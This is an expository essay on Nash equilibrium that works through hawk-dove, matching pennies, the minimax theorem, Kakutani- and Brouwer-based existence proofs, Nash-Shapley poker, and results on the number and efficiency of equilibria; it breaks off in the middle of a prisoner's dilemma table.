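# Equilibria among self-interested agents: Nash's existence theorem and its limits

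## What does it mean for self-interested agents to be in equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each participant also depends on what the others do. Its most widely used idea is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Drivers who all keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who moved to the left would be more likely to crash.

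The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot used a version of this idea of equilibrium in 1838 for firms competing in a single market. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a general theory of games, but for players who make no agreements with each other, it solved only two-player games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John Nash, a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton, removed both restrictions in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), proving that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many options, has at least one equilibrium.

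### A game and its parts

Hawk-dove, a small game from biology, contains every concept used in the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed it in their paper *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Two animals arrive at the same piece of food. Each can fight for it (hawk), or put on a display and back off if the other fights (dove). The table shows the payoff to the animal that chooses the row, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that animal.

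| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs fit a meal worth 2 and an injury worth −6. Two hawks each have an even chance of the meal or the injury, for an average of −2, and two doves share the meal.

The animals are the players, or agents. Hawk and dove are their pure strategies, that is, definite choices of one option. Because there are finitely many players with finitely many pure strategies each, hawk-dove is a finite game. An agent can also leave the choice to chance and play hawk with probability 1/3, say, and dove otherwise. That is a mixed strategy. The agents randomise independently, so one animal's draw carries no information about the other's. If the first animal plays hawk with probability q and the second with probability p, both fight with probability qp, and the first animal's payoff is the average over the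 four possible meetings:

−2qp + 2q(1 − p) + 0(1 − q)p + 1(1 − q)(1 − p).

The theory takes it that agents value a lottery by this average, the expected payoff.

A best reply is a strategy that gives an agent its highest payoff when the others' strategies stay fixed. The best reply to a certain hawk is dove (0 beats −2), and the best reply to a certain dove is hawk (2 beats 1). A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Written out, a list s is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every strategy t that i could use instead,

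uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s with t in place of i's own strategy),

where uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff.

Hawk-dove has three equilibria. In two of them, one animal plays hawk and the other plays dove. In the third, each plays hawk with probability 1/3. If one animal plays hawk with probability p, the other's expected payoff is −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p from hawk and 1 − p from dove. Hawk is better when p is below 1/3, and dove is better when p is above it. At p = 1/3, both give 2/3, and so does every mixture of the two, so neither animal can gain by changing its strategy.

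The calculation rests on a test that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, derived for all finite games: a list of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when no agent ever uses a pure strategy that has a lower payoff, against the others' behaviour, than another one available to it. An agent that mixes must therefore be indifferent between the options it mixes. The first animal would get an expected payoff of 2/3 however it played. The second animal's payoffs fix the first's probability at 1/3, because at any other value the second would no longer be indifferent. The economist John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash, thought mixed equilibria potentially unstable because an agent in one has infinitely many other best replies. He made this point at the prize seminar, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*.

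An approximate equilibrium is often enough. An ε-equilibrium is a list of strategies from which no agent can gain more than ε (epsilon), a small number, by changing only its own strategy. If both animals play hawk with probability 0.3, each earns 0.73 on average, and either could raise that to at most 0.8 by always playing hawk. Their strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.07. If both always play dove, they are much further from equilibrium, since either would gain a full point by switching to hawk.

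### Whose interest?

A self-interested agent picks whatever gives it the highest expected payoff. The payoff may count anything the agent cares about, so the agent need not be selfish. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes the usual assumption as agents "pursuing their own welfare, as they see it". Similarly, the player in *Economic Fables* does what they consider best, given what is objectively possible.

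Altruists can therefore be in equilibrium as well as egoists. If the table above records food and injury, we can give each animal a payoff equal to its own result plus half of the other's. Two hawks now get −3 each, a hawk meeting a dove still gets 2, the dove gets 1, and two doves get 1.5 each. Against an animal that plays hawk with probability p, the expected payoff is 2 − 5p for hawk and 1.5 − 0.5p for dove, and the two are equal at p = 1/9. Concern for the other animal has reduced how often each plays hawk from one time in three to one in nine, but Nash's theorem applies to this game as it did to the first. The theorem also applies to spiteful animals. If an animal cares only about coming out ahead, its payoff is its own result minus the other's. Against a hawk it gets 0 by fighting and −2 by yielding, and against a dove it gets 2 by fighting and 0 by sharing. It does better by fighting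 whatever the other does, so two such animals are in equilibrium when both play hawk.

So the fact that people are often kind is no objection to the theorem, since kindness changes the payoffs and hence the game. But Mailath calls the hypothesis of self-interest tautological without further structure, and this seems right, because if an observer may choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour will count as somebody's best reply. Calling behaviour an equilibrium rules out alternatives only once the payoffs are settled on other grounds.

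The theory excludes binding agreements from the start. The title of Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* refers to this exclusion, not to hostility. Each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Harsanyi distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative games by whether players can commit themselves, so even two devoted friends are in a non-cooperative game if they cannot bind themselves to a plan.

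Payoffs also have no common scale across agents. Multiplying all of one animal's payoffs by ten and adding three doesn't change its best replies, so the equilibria stay the same. Nash's (1950) doctoral dissertation, *Non-Cooperative Games*, the basis for his later article of the same name, concludes that the payoffs of different players are "effectively incomparable". An altruist's payoff may include another's meals and injuries, as above, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't compare one agent's satisfaction with another's.

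### Compact, continuous, convex

Three geometric properties determine where equilibria are certain to exist, and one of them is compactness. Suppose a person wants to stand as far east as possible in a field. If the field ends at a fence the person can touch, there is a best place to stand. If the field goes on for ever, or if the person may not stand on its boundary, there is always a better spot a little further east, so there is no best choice. A set of choices is **compact** if it is bounded and contains its own edges, which rules out both problems.

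A payoff is **continuous** when a slight change in strategies changes it only slightly, as a small turn of a shower tap slightly changes the flow of water. The payoff from catching a train is not continuous in arrival time, because someone who reaches the platform a second after the doors close misses the train.

A set is **convex** when the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A round pond is convex, but a horseshoe-shaped one is not, because the straight line between its tips crosses dry land.

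Hawk and dove alone are two separate points. Mixed strategies add the line between them, from "never fight" to "always fight", and this line, ends included, is compact and convex. With three options the mixed strategies form a triangle, and with more they form its higher-dimensional equivalents. Expected payoff changes continuously with the probabilities, as the formula for the four meetings shows. Any finite game therefore has all three properties once its agents can randomise, and Nash's proof uses all of them.

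### Who plays hawk one time in three?

In hawk-dove, the calculation gives a probability of 1/3 but leaves open what that probability describes. Nash gave two interpretations in the closing pages of his dissertation. Harold Kuhn, a mathematician who had known Nash at Princeton, told the Nobel seminar that they appear in none of Nash's other publications.

One interpretation of equilibrium applies to a game that rational players play once, knowing its full structure. Nash required a rational prediction of their behaviour to be unique, to be something the players could work out, and to give no player who knew it a reason to depart from it. Suppose a theorist predicts that each animal will fight with probability 1/2. Against such an opponent, hawk has an expected payoff of 0 and dove 1/2, so an animal that believed the prediction would play dove, and the prediction would fail. A prediction that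 is common knowledge among the players can therefore come true only if it is an equilibrium.

The argument's weak point, as Mailath objects, is that it needs a theory that already predicts one outcome, "and that is precisely what is at issue". Hawk-dove has three equilibria, and in two of them one animal plays hawk while the other plays dove. If each animal follows the one in which it plays hawk, they fight. Nash called a game "solvable" only if combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium, and admitted that in other games one may have to choose among the equilibria by "good heuristic reasons". Symmetry is a fairly good reason in hawk-dove, because if nothing tells the two animals apart and both reason in the same way, they can hardly conclude that one of them should yield. Nash proved in the 1951 article that every finite game has an equilibrium that treats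 identically placed players alike, and in hawk-dove the only such equilibrium is the one at 1/3.

This reading still has a player carefully randomising between options with equal payoffs. The economist Hans Jørgen Jacobsen notes that such randomisation is hard to reconcile with treating equilibrium as a prediction of actual play. Harsanyi's solution, as Eric van Damme described it at the Nobel seminar, is to treat the mixture as the other players' beliefs about what the player will do. On this view, the second animal thinks there is a one-third chance that the first will fight, though the first may already have decided.

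Nash's other answer, the "mass action" interpretation, does not require participants to know the structure of the game or to have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only need to gather experience of the payoffs from different options. Nash imagined a population of participants for each position in the game. Each round brings together one randomly chosen member of each population, and each option is used with a stable frequency within its population. Members of different populations do not collaborate, so the probability of any combination of options is the product of their frequencies, as with independent mixed strategies. Participants learn from experience to use only the options with the best payoffs, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

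In hawk-dove the two positions are alike, so one population can fill both. Suppose it has 900 animals, of which 300 always fight and 600 never do. Roughly one meeting in nine is a fight, four in nine pit a hawk against a dove, and four in nine are peaceful. Hawks and doves both average 2/3. No animal randomises or calculates; the chance lies in who meets whom. With 400 hawks, a hawk would average about 2/9 and a dove 5/9, so the animals' experience would favour not fighting. With 200 hawks, it would favour fighting. Whether a population that adjusts in this way settles down is a separate question. Separate populations for the two positions, as in Nash's own version, allow other equilibria. For example, if residents always meet newcomers, it is also an equilibrium for all residents to fight and all newcomers to yield.

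This second reading stayed almost unknown for decades. In their contribution to the Nobel seminar, Peter Hammerstein and Reinhard Selten recalled that textbooks left it out, and that biologists, who think of strategies as inherited programs, came to the same view independently. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) see the passage as anticipating evolutionary game theory, the field that grew out of the biologists' work.

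At the same seminar the economist Jörgen Weibull put the reading into equations and exposed Nash's assumption that participants learn the payoff of every option, including options nobody uses. If animals only copy one another, a population made up entirely of doves stays that way, even though the first hawk would get a payoff of 2 and the doves get 1, so a population can be steady without being in equilibrium. Weibull showed that a population of imitators is in equilibrium if every option is present, the share using each option is steady, and imitation favours some option with an above-average payoff whenever one exists.

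Nash also expected only "some sort of approximate equilibrium" in practice, because players' information and the frequencies are imperfect. His dissertation notes that groups in economics and international politics sometimes play such a game "without being aware of it". The ε-equilibrium measures how close the approximation is. For example, in a population with 30 per cent hawks, a dove that turned hawk would gain 0.1 per meeting, and a hawk that turned dove would lose 0.1.

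## Why does every finite game have an equilibrium?

Hawk-dove has three equilibria, but finding them required the particular payoffs in its table. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, whatever its payoffs. A pure strategy counts as a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on one option, so an equilibrium need not involve randomness.

The theorem would be false if players could use only pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better with the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If each player shows heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against the other player's.

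### The minimax theorem

In 1928, von Neumann asked how a player in any game, with any number of players, should play to get the best result. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes how von Neumann first simplified the idea of a game. He replaced rolls of dice and deals of cards with averages, and he defined a strategy as a complete plan for what a player will do in every possible situation. Each player picks a plan without knowing the others'. A plan for noughts and crosses, for example, includes a reply to every position. The number of such plans is large but finite, so a game with turns can also be a finite game, and Nash's theorem then applies to it.

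Von Neumann could prove that optimal strategies exist only for two players whose payoffs always add up to zero, as in matching pennies. In such a game a player can ask what payoff a strategy guarantees even against the most damaging reply. With pure strategies alone, the first player in matching pennies can guarantee only −1, and the second can hold the first only to 1. By showing heads half the time, the first player guarantees an average of 0, and the second can hold the first to 0 in the same way. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to all finite two-player zero-sum games: if players can mix, the most that one can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. With x and y for the two mixed strategies and u for the first player's expected payoff,

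max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

Nash remarked in 1950 that for two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. Suppose a pair of strategies is an equilibrium that gives the first player v. The first player cannot get more than v against the second's strategy, so that strategy holds the first player to at most v. The second player cannot push the first below v, so the first player's strategy guarantees at least v. Conversely, if the first player can guarantee v and the second can hold them to v, the strategies that do so are best replies to each other and therefore form an equilibrium.

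It follows that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs. In hawk-dove, by contrast, an animal gets 2, 0 or 2/3 depending on the equilibrium, and playing cautiously does not lead to an equilibrium. Only dove guarantees an animal at least 0, but if both play dove, each would gain by switching to hawk. For larger games, von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed the "stable set", a solution for players who form coalitions. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a game need not have a stable set, whereas Nash had proved by page 6 of his 27-page thesis that every finite game has an equilibrium.

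### Fixed points

Nash published two proofs that an equilibrium exists, and both work by showing that a certain map has a fixed point. A map assigns to each point of a set a point of the same set, and a fixed point is one that the map assigns to itself. If the points are lists of strategies, one for each player, and the map changes every list except the equilibria, then any theorem that guarantees that the map has a fixed point also guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

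The simplest fixed-point theorem concerns a line segment. Let f be a continuous function that takes each number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Then f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(x) = x.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved the same for any finite number of dimensions: every continuous map of a non-empty, compact, convex set into itself has a fixed point. All three properties matter:

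- The map that sends each number halfway towards 1 has only the fixed point 1. On a segment that lacks its endpoint 1, and so is not compact, it has none.
- A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which is not convex.
- A map that sends every number below 1/2 to 1, and all the others to 0, is not continuous and jumps over the diagonal.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to best replies, because an agent can have many best replies to the same behaviour. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules that assign a set of points to each point. If the assigned sets are non-empty and convex, and the graph of the rule is closed, meaning that it contains its edges, then some point belongs to its own assigned set.

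In hawk-dove, an animal's best reply is to play hawk with probability 1 if its opponent plays hawk with probability below 1/3, and with probability 0 if the opponent's probability is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, every mixture is a best reply, so the graph of best replies includes a vertical line from 0 to 1 that joins the two flat pieces. Without this line, the graph would jump over the diagonal. The diagonal crosses the line at 1/3, the probability of playing hawk in the mixed equilibrium.

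### The 1950 proof

The argument in Nash's 1950 paper takes less than a page. He credited the mathematician David Gale with the suggestion to use Kakutani's theorem.

The points in this proof are lists of mixed strategies, one for each player. In hawk-dove, a list gives each animal's probability of playing hawk, so the lists fill a square. With more players or options, the set of lists has more dimensions but is still compact and convex.

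The rule assigns to each list all the lists that consist of best replies to it. Nash said that these lists "counter" the original. In hawk-dove, at the list (0.2, 0.5), the first animal faces an opponent that fights half the time, so its best reply is to yield. The second faces an opponent that fights one time in five, so its best reply is to fight. The only list that counters (0.2, 0.5) is therefore (0, 1). Every list in the square counters (1/3, 1/3), so (1/3, 1/3) counters itself.

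Three conditions remain to be checked before Kakutani's theorem applies. The first is that every list has at least one counter. A mixture's expected payoff is the average of its options' payoffs, so no mixture can beat the best pure option, and among finitely many options there is a best one.

The set of counters must also be convex. If two strategies each give an agent its highest possible payoff M, then using one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7 gives 0.3M + 0.7M = M. So any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. This is true for each agent, so the set of counters contains the straight line between any two of its points.

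Finally, the graph must be closed. Suppose lists P₁, P₂, … approach a list P, lists Q₁, Q₂, … approach a list Q, and each Qₖ counters Pₖ. Then Q must counter P. If it did not, some agent would have a strategy that did better against P than its part of Q, by some definite margin. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so for large enough k the same strategy would also do better against Pₖ than the agent's part of Qₖ, which is impossible because Qₖ counters Pₖ. In hawk-dove, for instance, hawk is the best reply when the opponent plays hawk with probability 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on. At the limit of 1/3, hawk is still a best reply, although dove does equally well.

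Kakutani's theorem now implies that some list of strategies counters itself. Each strategy in that list is a best reply to the others, so the list is an equilibrium.

### The 1951 proof

Nash gave a different proof in 1951 and called it "a considerable improvement". It uses only Brouwer's theorem, so it needs a continuous rule that assigns exactly one list to each list. Nash's new rule moves some probability towards every option that does better than the agent's current average, instead of sending each agent straight to a best reply.

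For each of an agent's options, the gain is the payoff from playing that option for certain minus the agent's current expected payoff, or 0 if the difference is negative. If p is the option's current probability, its adjusted probability is

p′ = (p + gain) / (1 + sum of the agent's gains).

Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. All agents adjust at once, each against the others' old strategies. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, the cut-off at 0 creates no jump, and the denominator is never smaller than 1. The new list therefore varies continuously with the old one, so by Brouwer's theorem the rule leaves at least one list unchanged.

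The unchanged lists are exactly the equilibria. In an equilibrium, no option has a higher payoff than the agent's average, so all gains are 0 and p′ = p.

For the converse, consider one agent in an unchanged list. The agent's expected payoff is an average over the options it uses. These options cannot all be better than the average, so at least one of them has a gain of 0. The formula turns this option's probability p into p / (1 + sum of gains). Since p is positive and has not changed, the sum of gains must be 0. No option then improves on the agent's current payoff, and no mixture does either, because a mixture's payoff is an average of its options' payoffs. This is true of every agent, so the list is an equilibrium.

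The option with zero gain matters because, if every option gained in proportion to its probability, the formula would return the old probabilities even though the agent could do better. In *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown give the whole argument from first principles, including a proof of Brouwer's theorem that cuts a triangle into smaller triangles and counts those whose corners carry different labels.

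### Following the map

Suppose both animals in hawk-dove start by playing hawk with probability 0.5. Hawk then has an expected payoff of 0 and dove 0.5, for an average of 0.25. Dove has a gain of 0.25 and hawk has none, so the probability of hawk falls to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. At 0.4, hawk gives 0.4, dove gives 0.6 and the average is 0.52, so dove's gain is 0.08 and the probability of hawk falls to 0.4/1.08, or about 0.370. The next two values are about 0.356 and 0.347, and the sequence approaches 1/3.

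The proof shows only that the map has a fixed point, so agents who apply the map repeatedly may not reach it. If we multiply all the payoffs in hawk-dove by ten, the equilibria stay the same but the gains are ten times as large, and the map overshoots. Starting from 0.5, the probability of hawk goes to about 0.14, then 0.85, then 0.06. With the original payoffs, even a small difference between the animals can move them away from 1/3 and towards the equilibrium in which one always fights and the other always yields. If one starts at 0.4 and the other at 0.3, the map takes them to about 0.43 and 0.28, then to 0.48 and 0.26.

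In matching pennies, applying the map repeatedly moves the players' strategies around the equilibrium, where each shows heads with probability 0.5. If the first player starts at 0.55 and the second at 0.5, the next four pairs of probabilities are about (0.55, 0.45), (0.50, 0.42), (0.43, 0.42) and (0.38, 0.50), each further from the equilibrium than the one before.

*Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) showed that in games with two players and two options each, the map always behaves in one of three ways. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, Becker and colleagues, 2008) calls the behaviour trivial when one option is better whatever the other player does, "elliptic" in games like matching pennies, and "hyperbolic" in games like chicken, which has the same pattern of payoffs as hawk-dove. Near a hyperbolic fixed point, a map pulls points in along some directions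 and pushes them away along others, as it did with the animals that started alike and those that started apart.

### Agents in identical positions

Two animals that start alike stay alike under the map, because the formula treats them the same way. Nash used this fact to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of its symmetries, where a symmetry is a relabelling of players and options that leaves the payoffs unchanged. These symmetries include more than swaps between identically placed players.

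The proof applies Brouwer's theorem to only the lists that respect the symmetries. There is always at least one, in which every agent gives all its options equal probability. Any weighted average of two such lists also respects the symmetries, so the set is convex, and it is also compact. The 1951 map depends only on the payoffs, so it takes symmetric lists to symmetric lists and must have a fixed point among them. In hawk-dove, the symmetric lists form the diagonal of the square, from "both always yield" to "both always fight". The map takes this line segment continuously into itself, and its only fixed point there is at 1/3.

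A symmetry of a game can swap the players, rename their options, or do both, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*. The players in matching pennies have opposite aims, so swapping them changes the game. But if we also exchange the names of heads and tails for one player, the payoffs are the same as before. An equilibrium that respects this symmetry must give heads and tails the same probability. In rock-paper-scissors, we can rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock for both players without changing the game, so all three options must have probability 1/3. Symmetry alone therefore determines the equilibrium in both games.

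Respecting a game's symmetries can lower the players' payoffs. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players who cannot confer each name a colour. Each gets 12 if both say yellow, both say blue or both say green, 10 if both say red, and nothing if they differ. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a strategy that respects the symmetries must give them equal probability. Players who mix over these three colours match one time in three, for an average payoff of 4. Under this restriction, the best they can do is both say red, although three other equilibria would give them 12.

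### Three-player poker

To illustrate his theory with "a more or less realistic case", Nash solved a small poker game with the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Three players each put in two chips and receive one card, which is equally likely to be high or low. They take turns to pass or to open the betting with two more chips. Once somebody opens, the other two can each call by putting in two chips, or drop out. Among the players who bet, those with the highest card share the pot. If nobody bets, the players take their chips back.

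Nash found the equilibrium without using his map. He ruled out most of the possible moves, either because another move was always at least as good or because including them led to a contradiction, and then solved equations for the rest. There is exactly one equilibrium. The first player opens with a high card about 31 per cent of the time and never with a low one. If the first player passes, the second opens with a high card about 83 per cent of the time and bluffs with a low card about 4 per cent of the time. If both pass, the third player always opens with a high card and bluffs with a low one about 64 per cent of the time. Nobody calls with a low card. On average the third player wins 0.243 chips per deal, while the first loses 0.147 and the second 0.096, so acting last is an advantage.

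The first player's probability of opening with a high card is (21 − √321)/10, which is irrational. A game with three or more players may have no equilibrium in which all the probabilities are rational, even when every payoff is a whole number. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has one. In such a game, an agent's expected payoff from an option is a sum of the other agent's probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, so making the options equally good leads to linear equations. With three players, the probabilities of the other two are multiplied together, and the resulting equations can have square roots in their solutions. In that case, a computer working with ordinary fractions can find only an ε-equilibrium.

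### How often is randomising necessary?

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium and hawk-dove has two. Drawing payoffs at random is one way to find out which case is more typical. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results, which for two players go back to 1968. If all payoffs are drawn independently and there are no ties, the chance that a game has at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as either the number of options or the number of players grows.

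Suppose two players have m options each and their payoffs are drawn independently at random. A combination of options is an equilibrium if each player's option is the best reply to the other's. Each option has probability 1/m of being the best reply, so each of the m² combinations is an equilibrium with probability 1/m², and the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for every m. In large games this number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, nearly independent events, so the chance of having no pure equilibrium is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. With only two options each, seven games in eight have a pure equilibrium. The exceptions are games in which the best replies go round in a circle, as in matching pennies.

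These figures assume that payoffs never tie. According to *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019), if ties are possible in games with two options per player, the number of pure equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players. Real games are not drawn at random, so 63 per cent is not an estimate for markets or animal contests. But it does show that games like matching pennies, which have no pure equilibrium, are common.

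### Where the proofs use each assumption

Nash's theorem places no restriction on what the agents want or how sharply their interests conflict. Its assumptions concern the size of the game and the way agents randomise and value chances:

- **Finitely many players.** Each expected payoff is then a finite sum of products of probabilities, which makes it continuous. The 1950 proof uses this continuity to show that the graph is closed, and the 1951 proof uses it to show that the map does not jump.
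- **Finitely many options.** One of an agent's options is then always at least as good as the rest, so every list has a counter. The mixtures also form a compact set with finitely many dimensions, as the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani require. If the player who names the larger whole number wins, no number is a best reply to all the others, and there is no equilibrium.
- **Payoffs linear in an agent's own probabilities.** The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its options. In the 1950 proof this makes the set of best replies convex. In the 1951 proof it ensures that the agent uses some option with zero gain, and that no mixture is an improvement if no pure strategy is. An agent that dislikes uncertainty for its own sake may not value mixtures in this way.
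- **Independent randomising.** Each agent can choose any mixture whatever the others choose, so the lists form a convex set, and the separate mixtures determine everyone's expected payoff. Both proofs rely on this from the start, when they define a rule on lists of strategies. If each animal in hawk-dove fights half the time, independent draws give each an average of 0.25. A shared coin that always sends one to fight and the other to yield would give each an average of 1, although each would still fight half the time.

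## Is the equilibrium good for the society, and is there only one?

Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium can leave every agent badly off, and the game may have many others.

### The contribution game

A thousand agents hold 1 unit each and decide independently whether to keep it or put it into a common fund. The fund grows a hundredfold, and all the agents then share it equally, including those who put in nothing. Each unit put in becomes 100, of which the giver gets back 0.1. Giving leaves an agent 0.9 worse off than keeping, whatever the others do, so keeping is the only best reply. Nobody gives, and each agent ends with 1 unit, although each would have ended with 100 if everyone had given.

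Every agent prefers 100 to 1, so we can judge this outcome without comparing one agent's payoff with another's. Economists call an outcome efficient if no other outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none, and this equilibrium is far from efficient. If the fund grew nine-hundredfold, the agents would still give nothing, because a giver would get back only 0.9 of the 1 given, and each agent would miss out on 900. With hundredfold growth and fewer than 100 agents, a giver would get back more than 1, so everyone would give.

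A little concern for others also changes the result. A gift leaves the giver 0.9 units worse off and the other 999 agents 99.9 units better off in total. If each agent values a unit in someone else's hands at more than 0.9/99.9, or 1/111, of a unit in its own, giving is always its best reply.

Inefficient equilibria are also common in games that don't involve public funds. Dubey (1978), in *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that in almost every finite game, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player uses a pure strategy. In hawk-dove, the equilibrium in which both animals randomise gives each 2/3, although each would get 1 if both always yielded.

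None of this counts against Nash's theorem, which is a claim only about stability. Dubey did not find the result very surprising, since efficiency is "generally an outcome of cooperation" and Nash's theory leaves out binding agreements. A bad equilibrium lasts, like a good one, because no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. Agents in equilibrium may all be poor, but that is a fault of the game, and the remedy is to change its payoffs or the agents' options. The possible gain depends on the game. In some models of drivers choosing their own routes, for instance, the loss compared with the best outcome has a fixed limit.

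### Too many equilibria

The contribution game has one equilibrium, and it is bad. Other games have some good equilibria and many bad ones. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town with k cafés, and each picks one to wait in. Both get 1 if they pick the same café and 0 if they don't.

If both friends pick with equal probability from the same m cafés, each of those cafés offers a 1/m chance of meeting and every other café offers none, so neither friend can gain by changing strategy. There are no other equilibria. In equilibrium, each friend goes only to the cafés the other is most likely to visit, so both must use the same cafés, each with the same probability. With k cafés, there is therefore one equilibrium for each non-empty set of cafés, or 2ᵏ − 1 in total. Two cafés give 3 equilibria, three give 7 and ten give 1,023. The friends are certain to meet in only ten of those 1,023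 equilibria, and in the rest they miss each other at least half the time.

Nash's theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria rather than another, even when everybody prefers the same one. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) gives an example in which two friends get 5 each if they go to an amusement park together, 3 each if they go camping together and nothing if they split up. Both going camping is an equilibrium, because a friend who went to the park alone would get nothing.

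Quint and Shubik showed in *A theorem on the number of Nash equilibria in a bimatrix game* (1997) that a two-player game with n options per player can have any odd number of equilibria from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1. They conjectured that 2ⁿ − 1 is the maximum, except in degenerate games, which can have infinitely many. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) proved the conjecture for five options, where the maximum is 31. The conjecture is false for six or more options. In 1999, Bernhard von Stengel found a game with six options per player and 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63.

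Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, think that games like this one are unlikely to arise in practice, because they depend on very precise payoffs. But a game can have many equilibria without such precise payoffs. The same paper cites a result that, under certain assumptions, the average number of equilibria in a two-player game with random payoffs grows exponentially with the game's size. Almost all of these equilibria involve randomising, since such games have on average only one pure equilibrium.

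### Why the number is almost always odd

Hawk-dove has three equilibria, matching pennies has one, and the café game has 2ᵏ − 1, all odd numbers. The economist Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. Harsanyi explained in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* that "almost every" means the exceptions form a set of measure zero when a game's payoffs are treated as the coordinates of a point. A game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range therefore has probability 0 of being an exception.

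An exception is easy to build by hand. Two agents each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, both choosing A and both choosing B. The second is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone still gets 0. If we raise the payoff from both choosing B to 0.01, a third equilibrium appears, in which each agent chooses A about 1 per cent of the time. If we lower that payoff to −0.01, only the equilibrium at A remains.

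Harsanyi's proof gradually turns an easy game into the game of interest. In the easy game, an agent's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of its own probabilities, which is highest when all its options are equally likely, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Harsanyi then gives each agent the payoff

(1 − t) × (original payoff) + t × (sum of logarithms)

and lets t fall from 1 to 0. As t changes, the equilibria trace out curves. A curve cannot stop partway, and it cannot leave through the side, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and no agent will let any probability reach 0 while t is positive. So each curve must end either at t = 1, where there is only one equilibrium, or at t = 0, at an equilibrium of the original game. One curve starts from the single equilibrium at t = 1 and leads to an equilibrium at t = 0. Every other curve that reaches t = 0 has both ends there and so accounts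 for two equilibria. Leaving aside the exceptional games, the total is one plus an even number.

In hawk-dove, one curve leads from "both fight half the time" to the equilibrium at 1/3, and another joins the two equilibria in which one animal fights and the other yields. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends the result to large classes of games whose payoffs are polynomials in the agents' strategies.

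Oddness gives an analyst who has found two equilibria a reason to look for a third, but it doesn't help in choosing among them. In two-player zero-sum games, the players don't need to choose. By the minimax theorem, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the players will be in equilibrium even if they have different equilibria in mind. In the café game, however, two friends who have different equilibria in mind may sit in different cafés.

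Zero-sum games are guaranteed to have the same payoffs in every equilibrium only when there are two players. We can make hawk-dove a zero-sum game by adding a spectator who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the animals' payoffs. The animals still have the same three equilibria, with the same differences in payoffs.

### Groups that move together

The friends who go camping are stuck only because neither can change the plan alone. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) uses a stricter test. A list of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no group of agents can all raise their payoffs by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. Since a group may have a single member, every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Going to the park is a strong equilibrium, but going camping is not, because both friends would gain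 by switching to the park together.

Nash's theorem has no counterpart for strong equilibria, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two suspects each choose whether to confess. In the version that Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, uses, a suspect's payoff is 11 minus the years spent in prison:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
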